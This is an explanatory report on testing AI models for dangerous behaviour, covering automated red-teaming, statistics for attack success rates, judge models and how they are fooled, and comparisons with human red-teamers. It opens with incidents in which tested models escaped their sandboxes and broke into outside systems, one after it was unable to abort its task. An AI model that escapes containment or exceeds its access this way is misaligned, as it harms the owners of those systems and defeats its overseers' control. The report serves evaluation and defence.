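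The model also needs a way to stop. In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

If somebody had noticed and reported the January incident, Irregular could have checked its other environments before the next known incidents, which began in April. Public reports can also help other companies. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic's search. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about its models two days later.

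A regulator should ask for a quick notice of the basic facts and a fuller analysis later, because Anthropic's July report missed an incident and gave an explanation the company has since revised. The notice should include the number of runs and the number of affected organisations. According to The Decoder, METR says independent researchers need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models themselves to investigate thoroughly. Testers would have to keep the transcripts and model versions from the start.

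### What the conditions cost

When a model is tested with its usual safeguards on, the result reflects both the model and the safeguards. That is useful for a product that customers will use, but it can hide what the model could do for a developer who runs it internally without safeguards, or for a thief who steals it. For example, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. This figure measures how readily a model attacks, not how skilled it is, but someone who saw only the safer result could badly underestimate the danger.

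The five conditions mostly avoid this problem because they restrict the model's surroundings. A tester can switch off the filters that make a model refuse to attack a simulated bank and still block any connection to a real bank.

Irregular argues that cutting off internet access makes a test less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. The firm has nevertheless cut it off entirely for the models it tests, according to Semafor. AISI is adding fine-grained network controls to its cyber ranges, which it already used in all its other evaluations, and will require a reason for any internet access.

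AISI had opened the connection so that agents could download tools. Testers could instead copy the tools that agents are likely to need into the sandbox beforehand, but this wouldn't let them test whether a model can research a victim online. Even a limited connection is a risk, since the agents got out through OpenAI's software server, which was a limited connection.

A sealed test can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. If the model completes an attack without the internet, it can presumably do so with it. If it fails, it might still have succeeded with a search engine. Testers should therefore report what network access the model had and which safeguards were on, and readers should treat a low score as a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

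Removing seemingly impossible tasks could also hide a sudden jump in skill, because a better model may be able to solve some of the 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks. A tester could keep those that a human expert has solved. For the rest, it could let the model declare a task impossible and end the run without a penalty.

The checks also take time. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and a serious escape drill could use up much of that. A developer can do part of the work before the waiting period starts by having an older model attack the sandbox while the new one is still training. The new model would then repeat the drill, because it may find a way out that the older one missed.

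## Running an automated red team and reading its result

Once a sandbox has passed its checks, the tester can start the attacks. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) traces the usual method of automated red-teaming to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez and colleagues, 2022). In the simplest version, the tester generates many attacks and keeps those that worked. Perez and colleagues also used the results to train the attacker to write better attacks.

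### The loop, step by step

The tester starts by stating the forbidden behaviour precisely enough for two people to agree on whether a reply shows it. Published tests often skip this step, and a target can then score badly just by being helpful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful requests and found many that a model could reasonably answer, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activity.

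The software can also change the definition. Padmakumar and colleagues had a language model expand each goal into detailed instructions for the attacker, and for some goals the model changed what the attacker was supposed to achieve. In one case the detector looked for a web address inside an image link, but the instructions didn't make clear that the target had to produce an image. No attack succeeded, so someone who saw only the score might have thought the targets were immune.

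Next, the tester chooses an attacker model. Models trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse to write attacks, so *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) used Mistral Large 2, which follows instructions well and has weaker safety training. But Padmakumar and colleagues got good results from Qwen3-8B, a small open model with ordinary safety training.

The attacker then needs varied starting points for generating attacks. Padmakumar and colleagues asked a much larger model for specific examples of each goal and for ways to disguise a request, then combined the two into 36,220 training instructions. Diao and colleagues argue that attacks rewritten from a list of example requests stay close to those examples in meaning, so they instead gave the attacker descriptions of invented people and had it write from each person's point of view.

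The tester sends the attacks to the target and stores every reply in full, along with the target's settings and any errors. Errors matter because software can log them as refusals. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, found that his software had logged 91 messages from an overloaded server as refusals by Claude. An early draft of the study had repeated the mistake. If a target's server failed this way during a red-team test, the target would look safer than it was.

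A judge model scores the replies, and any mistakes it makes affect every later step. The attacker then uses the scores to build on the attacks that did well and rewrite or drop the others. This repeats until the budget runs out or new attacks stop finding new faults.

Many of the successful attacks will be near-duplicates. To find them, the tester uses a small model to turn each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then groups attacks with similar lists into families. People can then read one or two attacks from each family. The tester should still calculate rates from the full set, because removing duplicates only from the successes would make the attack success rate look too low.

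Finally, people read a sample of the replies. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test with many reported successful attacks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The sample should include replies the judge marked as harmless, or nobody will notice the faults the judge missed.

### Fixed and trained attackers

A fixed attacker is a model that the tester prompts but doesn't train. Its attacks improve only through what the tester puts in the prompt, such as a failed attack and a request to rewrite it. Diao and colleagues first sent a small batch of attacks to six small open models and counted how many models each attack worked on. They then trained a separate model to predict that count from the attack alone, so they could sort a much larger batch without running the six models again. They sent attacks with low predicted counts back to the attacker to be rewritten.

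The 820 attacks with the highest predicted score worked 82 per cent of the time on GPT-4o and 44 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both targets date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. But the result shows that attacks developed on small models can work on larger ones from other companies.

Training an attacker changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Padmakumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as an attacker by reinforcement learning. For each instruction, the attacker wrote several attacks, the target answered them, and a judge model checked the answers against a list of questions written for that instruction's goal. A successful attack earned a reward of 1, a failed one earned 0, and output that the software couldn't read as an attack earned −0.2. Training then raised the probability of attacks that scored above the average for their instruction.

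The attacker's success rate rose from 34 per cent before training to 85 per cent after it on the kinds of goal used in training. On new kinds of goal, its rate rose from 21 to 29 per cent, and a version trained against a different target reached 38 per cent. These figures are lower partly because the researchers scored the new goals differently, using fixed pattern-matching programs that missed some harmful code. Each result comes from a single training run. Still, the before-and-after comparisons used the same scorer, so the training probably helped on new goals, though much less than on familiar ones. On some new goals, performance peaked early and then fell as training continued.

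Training an attacker of this size fits within a short waiting period. One pass through the training data took about 15 hours on two machines with eight chips each, and the best attacker needed three passes, or about two days. A frontier model would take much more computing power.

Unlike prompting, training also produces a new set of weights. Under an output rule, the developer would have to list the trained attacker as an output of the test and control its later use. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that their loop could be modified to keep the attacker fixed and train the target to resist it, so an auditor would need to check which model was being trained.

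### Why rewarding success gives many versions of one attack

Suppose an attacker knows two kinds of attack. One works 60 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and each exposes a different fault. If the attacker uses the better one for a share *q* of its attempts, its average reward is

0.6*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.3*q*

which is highest when *q* is 1. Training on success alone therefore pushes the attacker to drop the weaker attack, although the developer needs to know about both faults. Even if the two attacks worked equally well, the attacker would gain nothing by keeping both.

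The loss of variety can be small. Padmakumar and colleagues found that successful attacks from their trained models were only slightly more alike than those from the untrained model, perhaps because the instructions already specified so many different examples and disguises. They also added a reward for attacks that differed from a reference set. In one case this made the attacks more varied and more successful on new goals, but slightly less successful on familiar ones. In another, training collapsed and the attacker became nearly useless.

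*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this instability by using a fixed attacker and requiring the search to produce varied attacks. Its program changes the wording, structure or context of earlier attacks, and keeps a new version if it scores better or adds something different. The final set of at most 1,000 attacks must reach a minimum score for variety and expose faults in at least 80 per cent of the six categories tested, which include leaking data, misusing tools and deliberately underperforming.

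They tested the open model GPT-OSS-20B, then removed one condition at a time:

| Search | Faults found | Categories with a fault | New attack patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 47 | 6 of 6 | 12 |
| No coverage condition | 44 | 2 of 6 | 10 |
| No variety condition | 39 | 4 of 6 | 6 |
| No limit on the number of attacks | 52 | 6 of 6 | 13 |

Without the coverage condition, the search found almost as many faults but missed four categories entirely, which a developer who looked only at the total would hardly have noticed. Most of the benefit came from choosing attacks better, since removing the limit on attacks added only five faults, and the reported efficiency implies that this took about 4,700 attacks instead of 1,000.

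These results are for one main target, and the coverage condition is flawed because it counts a category as covered only when the search finds a fault there. A target that is sound in two of the six categories could never satisfy it. For a safety test, it would be better to require a minimum number of varied attempts in each category. The tester could then report a category with no faults as tested, and a reader could see how thoroughly the attacker had searched.

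### The most consistent attacker was not the most varied

Erdem's study shows how much the choice of attacker matters. He had four models attack the same deliberately vulnerable server 100 times each, with up to 25 steps per run. Most earlier studies had run each model one to ten times. The server had three weaknesses: a web shop open to a database attack, a remote login with a weak password, and a file server that anyone could read.

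The table leaves out Claude Sonnet 4. Server errors cut short 39 of its runs, and Erdem accidentally ran it at a higher temperature than the others, which makes a model's output more random.

| Attacker | Runs that exploited all three services | Distinct strategies | Runs that tried a stolen password on another service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 | 49 |
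| Qwen2.5-coder 14B | 25 | 69 | 57 |

Gemini was the most reliable, but it never tried the remote login with a password it had found on the file server. Real intruders do this routinely. A tester who used only Gemini because of its success rate would have had no evidence about that route.

The models' abilities may not explain the whole difference. Qwen could see its full history, while the software trimmed the other models' histories, and GPT-4o-mini usually took more steps than Gemini. The count of strategies is also a loose measure of variety, because it treats the same phases in a different order as a new strategy. Frontier systems have long since overtaken all of these small models, but it is worth using several attackers, whatever their skill, and recording which faults each one found as well as how often it succeeded.

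### One try and many tries

An unreliable attacker can make up for it by trying again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

GPT-4o-mini exploited all three services in 56 per cent of Erdem's runs. The chance that it would do so at least once in three independent runs is 1 − 0.44³, or about 91 per cent, higher than Gemini's 85 per cent in a single run.

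The same arithmetic makes many published comparisons misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported an 89 per cent success rate for one attack method, which had 392 tries at each request, and 31 per cent for another, which had only one. With 392 tries, an attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. When the researchers sent Llama 2 undisguised requests 50 times each at a high temperature, 83 per cent of the requests worked at least once.

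A tester can't calculate how many attacks will succeed at least once in many tries from their average success rate on a single try. Suppose that 100 attacks have an average success rate of 20 per cent. If 20 of them always work and 80 never do, 20 per cent will succeed at least once in ten tries. If every attack works a fifth of the time, about 89 per cent will. The tester therefore has to repeat each attack, and should do so about as many times as a real attacker could. For a public chatbot, that could easily be hundreds.

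Reports also need to state what they count. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a harmful response. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A reader can therefore estimate how many prompts are dangerous, but not how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

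### What a clean result proves

If a tester makes *n* independent tries and none succeeds, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 3/*n*. If the true success rate were *p*, the probability of no successes would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 10,000 tries without a success, the limit is 0.03 per cent. If the judge misses some successes, the true limit is higher.

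Small tests can rule out common faults but not rare ones. Kaur calculates how often a target with a given true rate would pass a test without a single failure:

| True rate of harmful replies | 520 tries | 2,100 tries | 10,000 tries | 100,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
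| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The smallest test in the table is the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. A target that fails once in 1,000 tries would pass it more often than not. That failure rate may be tolerable for a fault such as rude language, but not for help with a biological weapon. A test would need about 3,000 tries in a row without a failure to rule out that rate, and about 30,000 to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

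Better attackers can get more evidence from fewer tries. Kaur compares how often a red-team campaign succeeds against unsafe models with how often it succeeds against models whose risk is acceptable. If the rates are 90 and 10 per cent, one unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that the target is unsafe by nine. If the second rate is 85 per cent instead, it divides the odds by only 1.5. These figures are illustrative, and the success rate against acceptable-risk models is particularly hard to measure.

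The first rate is easier to estimate, because the tester can run the attacker on a reference model known to have the fault and report how often it succeeds. Without this check, a clean result may mean only that the attacker was weak. The estimate will still be too optimistic if the target recognises the test and behaves better than the reference model did.

### Similar attacks count for less

The 3/*n* rule assumes the tries are independent, but attacks from the same family are not independent. If a target resists one version of a disguised request, it will probably resist the next version too. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if the results within a family are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

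Take 10,000 attacks in 100 families of 100, with a correlation of 0.3 within each family. The standard correction divides the number of attacks by

1 + (100 − 1) × 0.3 = 30.7

so the 10,000 attacks carry about as much information as 326 independent ones. The limit on the success rate rises from 0.03 per cent to 3/326, or about 0.9 per cent, which is 30 times as high.

Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate and prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own success rate. In this example, the limit under that model is about 0.3 per cent. The simpler correction gives a more cautious limit, but by either calculation the uncorrected figure is at least ten times too low.

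Both calculations depend on the correlation, which can't be estimated from a clean result because no attack in any family succeeded. The tester has to estimate it from earlier tests in which some attacks worked. If the correlation were 1, each family would count as a single attack and the limit would be 3 per cent. Adding families would help much more than adding attacks to each family. With the correlation still at 0.3, 1,000 families of ten attacks would be equivalent to about 2,700 independent attacks instead of 326.

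Feeding scores back to the attacker creates another kind of dependence, because each attack builds on the results of earlier ones. Kaur therefore counts a whole adaptive campaign as one try, even if it contains 100 attacks. To get both a thorough search and a usable limit, a tester can first let the attacker learn from its results, then stop the learning and have it write a fresh batch of attacks for the measurement. The fresh batch still needs the correction for families.

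Even a correct upper limit on the success rate applies only to the kinds of attack in the test. If all 10,000 attacks were single messages in English, the result puts no limit on the success rate in Welsh or in long conversations. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Most of those users weren't attacking anything, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the tests resemble real attacks. Testers can at least list the families of attack they tried, with the number of attacks in each and the languages and conversation lengths covered.

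## Checking the model that grades the answers

The limit of 3/*n* on an attack's success rate holds only if the judge model detects every success. If the judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. Testers therefore need to measure how often a judge is wrong before they rely on it, usually by comparing its verdicts with people's.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

Testers usually give the judge the harmful request as well as the target's reply. If the judge returns a score, they choose a cut-off to turn the score into a verdict. The judge's written rule is called a rubric. Under the main rubric in *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), for example, the judge answers yes or no to whether the reply refuses the request and to whether it gives practical help with it, such as working steps or code.

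Some judges are general chat models that follow whatever rubric they receive. Others are guard models, trained to recognise unsafe content. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that most guard models have seen few or no examples of malware or data theft in training, so they will probably do badly in tests for those faults.

The rubric must also specify whether a reply has to be useful to count as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judges in red-team tests, counts a reply as harmful if the target tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work. Zhou and colleagues' rubric requires content that somebody could use. The first definition suits testing whether the target refuses, and the second suits testing how much it would help a criminal. A judge that is accurate under one definition may be inaccurate under the other.

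### Labelling a sample

To validate a judge, the tester draws a sample of replies from the test and has at least two people label each one, using the judge's rubric. The labellers work blind. In *SARSteer* (2025), for example, they did not know which model had written a reply, which defence it had used or what the judge had decided. The tester measures how often the labellers agree and has another person settle the disputed cases. The tester then compares the judge's verdicts with the final labels and calculates a miss rate and a false alarm rate for each kind of harm.

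The sample needs replies that the grading model flagged, replies that it passed, and enough real faults to measure how often it misses one. If faults are rare, a random sample will contain very few, so the tester should add known faults from earlier tests.

It also helps to calculate the judge's error rates separately for each target model. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two targets that both produce harmful replies half the time, and a judge that is right about 80 per cent of each target's replies. Yet the judge labels 46 per cent of the first target's replies harmful and 60 per cent of the second's. Those figures imply that it misses 24 per cent of the first target's harmful replies and only 10 per cent of the second's, while raising false alarms on 16 and 30 per cent of their harmless replies. Someone who checked only the judge's accuracy before trusting its labels would wrongly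 conclude that the first target was safer.

### When one reply in a hundred is faulty

Suppose that 1 per cent of a target's replies contain a real fault, and that the judge catches 90 per cent of the faults and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the harmless replies. For 10,000 replies, the counts would be:

| | Judge flagged | Judge passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless reply | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
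| Total | 387 | 9,613 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 3.87 per cent of replies as faulty, almost four times the true share. Only 90 of its 387 flags (23 per cent) are correct. Harmless replies outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so even its low false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct flags.

This problem does not show in the raw agreement rate. The judge agrees with the correct labels on 9,693 of the 10,000 replies, or 96.9 per cent, but a useless judge that passed every reply would agree on 99 per cent. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result from a small pilot, in which, for most types of label, the judge agreed with the author about as often as a judge that always gave the most common answer.

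Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance. Write *P*ₒ for the observed agreement and *P*ₑ for the agreement expected if each labeller kept the same share of flags but placed them at random. Then

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

In the example, the chance that both call a reply faulty is 0.01 × 0.0387, and the chance that both call it harmless is 0.99 × 0.9613. These add up to 0.9521, so kappa is (0.9693 − 0.9521) / (1 − 0.9521), or about 0.36. The judge that passes everything gets 0, and a perfect judge would get 1. According to *AdversaBench* (2026), values above 0.8 usually count as strong agreement and values from 0.6 to 0.8 as moderate.

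Kappa can mislead too, because it depends on what share of the replies are faulty. If half the replies were faulty, the same judge with the same error rates would get a kappa of 0.87. A tester could therefore make a judge look better by adding faulty replies to the sample.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their limits, shows how much kappa can vary within one study. One judge's kappa was 0.85 for violations that involved reading files, 0.37 for failures to follow instructions and about zero for two rarer kinds of violation. The paper attributes the near-zero values largely to the rarity of those violations. That may be right, but the values still give no evidence that the judge can detect those two kinds. A tester should publish the full table of counts for each kind of harm, so that readers can calculate the miss rate, the false alarm rate and kappa.

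### Correcting the reported rate

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for imperfect tests in 1978, and researchers now apply it to judge models. It reverses the formula for the rate that a judge reports. If *r* is the reported rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the true share of faults is

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

In the example, this is (0.0387 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.03) = 0.0087 / 0.87 = 0.01. The correction recovers the true rate of 1 per cent but doesn't show which 90 of the 387 flags are real.

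The result is exact only if the tester knows the judge's error rates exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the uncertainty in the corrected rate. If the tester had estimated the error rates from 1,000 harmless replies and 100 faulty ones, the 95 per cent margin would be about 1.3 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be anything from zero to 2.3 per cent. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, because a small error in it applies to all 9,900 harmless replies.

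The correction gets less stable as the judge gets worse, because the denominator approaches zero. It also can't help when a judge flags nothing, because there is no figure to scale up. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for AI agents that handle transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect, and on one set of conversations it reported no defects.

### When the error rates shift

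Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if faults become more or less common, but the judge's error rates must stay the same. Suppose the true share of faults remains 1 per cent and the tester keeps using the old error rates. If the false alarm rate has risen from 3 to 5 per cent on the new material, the corrected figure will be 3.3 per cent. If it has fallen to 2 per cent, the formula gives a negative number, which testers usually round up to zero, so the target appears to have no faults. If the false alarm rate is still 3 per cent but the judge now misses half the faults instead of a tenth, the corrected figure will be about 0.5 per cent.

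*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) provides a real example of such a shift in a judge's error rate. One person checked Claude Sonnet 3.5's verdicts on 855 pairs of replies, in which the target had answered once without a memory of earlier work and once with it. The judge wrongly flagged 35 of the 772 harmless replies written without memory (4.5 per cent), but 112 of the 678 written with it (16.5 per cent). The judge reported a fault rate of 34 per cent for all the replies written with memory, while the person found 21 per cent. Correcting the judge's figure with the error rates from the replies without memory would have given 32 per cent, hardly better than no correction.

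### How often judges disagree with people

Error rates in published comparisons vary widely. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) compared four safety judges with the majority view of three people on 100 replies. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared one judge with two safety experts on 270 replies. It reports a miss rate of 9.6 per cent and a false alarm rate of 3.7 per cent, but it divides both counts by all 270 replies. Dividing the misses by the number of faulty replies and the false alarms by the number of harmless ones gives about 13 per cent for both rates.

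| Comparison | Replies labelled | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiras and colleagues, four judges | 100 | 2 to 50% | 10 to 22% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | about 13% | about 13% |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 1.6% | 13.7% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, without memory | 855 | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 855 | 1.1% | 16.5% |

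Most of the false alarm rates are above the 3 per cent in the worked example. If the false alarm rate were 13 per cent and 1 per cent of replies had faults, more than nine in ten flags would be false.

Judges can do much worse on replies to attacks. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a first judge flagged 6,642 replies to red-team attacks as harmful, but the people who labelled them considered only 1,437 (22 per cent) harmful. The researchers then tested four other judges on a sample of these replies, half of them harmful, and on average the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because on some kinds of request they nearly all agreed on the wrong answer.

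These replies were unusually hard to judge, since the first judge had wrongly flagged every harmless one. Nobody labelled the replies it had passed, so the study can't show how many faults it missed. The study's figures are therefore a poor guide to how judges treat ordinary replies. But an automated red team produces many misleading replies, so the figures are a good reason for caution about its raw totals.

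Repeated tries make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless replies and an attacker tries the same request 100 times, the judge has about a 95 per cent chance of reporting at least one success even if the target never complies (assuming independent errors). In one comparison, an attack that makes up to 10,000 random variations of a request looked best, but it came last once the researchers had accounted for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged replies to each request instead of stopping at the first.

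### Style, wording and text aimed at the judge

A judge's verdict should depend on what a reply contains, so researchers test judges by changing how harmful replies are presented while keeping the harmful content. Eiras and colleagues had a model rewrite replies as stories, and people confirmed that this had not changed whether the replies were harmful. They separately put harmless text before and after each original reply, as a malicious model might to mislead a judge. The table shows the share of harmful replies that each judge missed.

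| Judge | Original replies | Rewritten as stories | Harmless text before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

Each figure is based on only 50 harmful replies, so small differences mean little. But WildGuard went from having the lowest miss rate on the original replies to missing every one once the researchers added harmless text. The HarmBench classifier handled the added text in the table, but its miss rate rose to 94 per cent when the researchers added a much longer harmless passage at the end.

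These judges are now old, and some newer ones resist such changes well. Zhou and colleagues added a fixed sentence or two to 600 replies and graded them with eight judges. When a harmful reply began with a token refusal, GPT-4o-mini reversed 19.9 per cent of its correct verdicts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed 0.4 per cent. Llama Guard 4 reversed 12.3 per cent of its correct verdicts when the added text claimed that the material was for a course. Another guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, never reversed more than 1.2 per cent, which is within its normal variation between runs.

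Running a judge several times does little to fix such errors. GPT-4o-mini still reversed 18.2 per cent of its verdicts when the researchers took the majority of three runs. The figure fell to 1.7 per cent when they gave the same model a shorter rubric with instructions to ignore tone and framing and grade only the harmful content.

The rubric can introduce errors. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), Weng, Feng and Xie reworded a safety policy and had three people certify that its meaning was unchanged. After allowing for the judges' normal inconsistency, the rewording reversed up to 9.1 per cent of verdicts. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front often had the largest effect. The four judges in the main test were small, cheap models, and the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol showed no reversals beyond its normal inconsistency. Testers should settle the rubric's wording before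 a test starts and try a few equivalent versions on the validation sample. If the results differ much, either the judge isn't reliable enough or the rubric is unclear.

### When the people disagree

Human labels are also imperfect. Agreement between the two safety experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had a kappa of 0.69. About 10 per cent of the cases in one labelled set that Weng and colleagues used are ambiguous, because the human label depends on whether the labeller applies a strict or a lenient standard.

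If two careful people disagree about a reply, a judge's verdict on it is weak evidence of the judge's quality. Testers should report error rates for clear and ambiguous cases separately. They should also count how often people disagree on each kind of harm, because frequent disagreement usually means the rubric needs rewriting. For a severe harm, it is safer to treat a disputed reply as a fault until a specialist has read it.

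Much of the labelling in these studies did not require specialist knowledge. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired people who had passed a ten-question quiz to label the rest. Such people can tell whether a target refused a request, but they probably can't tell whether instructions for growing a virus leave out a crucial step, or whether a chemical recipe would produce the intended substance. Those judgements need a biologist or a chemist, and preferably two, so that the tester can measure how often they agree.

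CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly concluded that organisations that automate red-teaming will probably still need subject experts. It reached this view after a red-teaming event at the hacking conference DEF CON, where a team of judges worked all weekend to assess every reported flaw by hand.

Some cybersecurity results are easier to grade because software can check them. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of a task, first counts the violations that software can verify and uses a judge model only for the rest. A tester can also run malware in a sealed sandbox to see whether it works. If it fails, an expert still has to decide whether a criminal could easily repair it.

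### Which verdicts people should read

The table compares three ways a tester can use limited time for human labelling on the 10,000 replies in the worked example.

| Method | Replies people label | 95% margin on the true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate both of the judge's error rates and correct its total | 1,000 harmless and 100 faulty | about 1.3 points |
| Ignore the judge and label a random sample | 1,000 | about 0.6 points |
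| Read every flag, and test the judge on known faults | 387 flags and 100 known faults | about 0.2 points |

The third method works best here because people remove the false alarms, so the tester doesn't need to know the false alarm rate. People would confirm 90 of the 387 flags. If the judge had caught 90 of the 100 known faults, the estimated number of faults in the test would be 90 / 0.9, or 100. The weakness is that the known faults may be easier to spot than the ones in the test. The known faults should include long replies, stories and replies that begin with a refusal. People should have found them without the judge's help, because using faults the judge had already caught would make its miss rate look too low.

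People should therefore read:

- every flag, or a random sample of about 400 if there are thousands, which gives the share of real faults to within about five percentage points;
- every reply for which the judge gave no verdict, because a provider may block dangerous material, as happened with 123 of 6,675 prompts in *Code as a Weapon* (2026);
- every reply on which two judges disagree, if the tester uses two;
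- a random sample of about 300 passed replies for each kind of harm, with specialists reading those on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

The sample of passed replies is mainly for finding kinds of fault missing from the known set. It gives only weak evidence about the total number of misses. If all 300 sampled replies proved harmless, up to 1 per cent of the passed replies could still be faulty, or 96 of the 9,613 in the example.

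For a single kind of harm, the flagged replies and the sample of passed ones total 687. If two people each spend five minutes on every reply, the reading takes about 115 hours, or roughly three working days for a team of five. That fits within a 14-day waiting period, but a test of ten kinds of harm would need a much larger team. A tester who can't find enough specialists could run fewer attacks for minor harms and keep the full check for the most dangerous ones.

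The tester should validate the judge again whenever the judge model, its version or the rubric changes, and whenever the judge grades a new target, attack method, language or kind of harm. A waiting period always involves a new target, so error rates from the previous model are only a starting point. Rerunning the judge on the known faults takes minutes. If it catches clearly fewer of them than before, or the share of false flags changes sharply, people should label a fresh sample before anyone uses the result. Weng and colleagues suggest publishing a "Judge Card" with each test, which records the exact model version, the date of the check, the number of repeat runs and how much the verdicts changed when the policy was reworded.

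An attacker that learns from a judge's scores may learn to fool the judge instead of the target, so the tester should score the final attacks with a second judge that was not used in the search. The second judge should preferably come from a different model family than the target, since a judge may favour outputs like its own. If the second judge confirms far fewer successes than the first, people should read the disputed replies before the tester reports an attack success rate.

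## How automated red-teaming compares with human testing

Once people have checked the judge, a tester knows roughly how often an automated red team succeeded, but not whether skilled people would have done better. Four comparisons of automated and human red-teaming appeared between April 2025 and October 2026. People did better in one and automation did better in three, though the result often depended on which people the researchers counted and how many attempts each side had.

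### What makes a comparison fair

For a fair comparison, human testers and attacker models have to attack the same targets, pursue the same goals and be scored by the same judge. The target should be the same version of a model, with the same filters. If people attack a model behind a filter while an attacker model attacks it without the filter, the filter alone may explain the difference in their success rates. The judge should score the results without knowing whether a person or a model produced them.

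A fair comparison should also give human and automated testers equal access. Anthropic found that government red-teamers discovered more sophisticated flaws when they had deeper access, including to prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with no protection. An attacker model that gets feedback on how close each attempt came to success has a similar advantage over a person who sees only refusals.

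Each side also needs a stated budget, and the winner can depend on whether that budget is measured in time or attempts. Suppose an attacker model makes 1,000 attempts an hour, of which one in 200 works, and a person makes 20 attempts an hour, of which one in 20 works. In an hour, the model averages five successes and the person one. If each gets only 20 attempts, the person still averages one success, but the model averages 0.1. The tester should choose the unit that limits real attackers. Attempts are limited for a criminal whose account the developer closes after a few refusals, but a thief with a stolen copy of the model can make as many as his computers allow.

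The comparison depends just as much on which people are chosen. Suppose 100 people enter an open contest, of whom ten are experts who succeed 60 per cent of the time and the other 90 succeed 2 per cent of the time. The average success rate is 7.8 per cent. An attacker model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time does almost four times as well as the average entrant but half as well as an expert. If all ten experts attack the same target independently, at least one of them will almost certainly succeed, so the model does far worse than the group.

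Entrants in real contests can be just as uneven in skill. In February 2025, Anthropic challenged the public to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with the model, and four teams shared $55,000 for passing all eight levels. Many of the others may have tried for only a few minutes out of curiosity. A developer worried about determined criminals therefore learns little if its attacker model beats the average entrant. It should compare the model with the best entrants, or with all of them together, because people share jailbreaks online.

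### Scripts and handwritten attacks on Crucible

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 days of attacks on Crucible, a free website where people try to trick language models into revealing hidden flags. The researchers' employer, Dreadnode, built and runs the site. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges.

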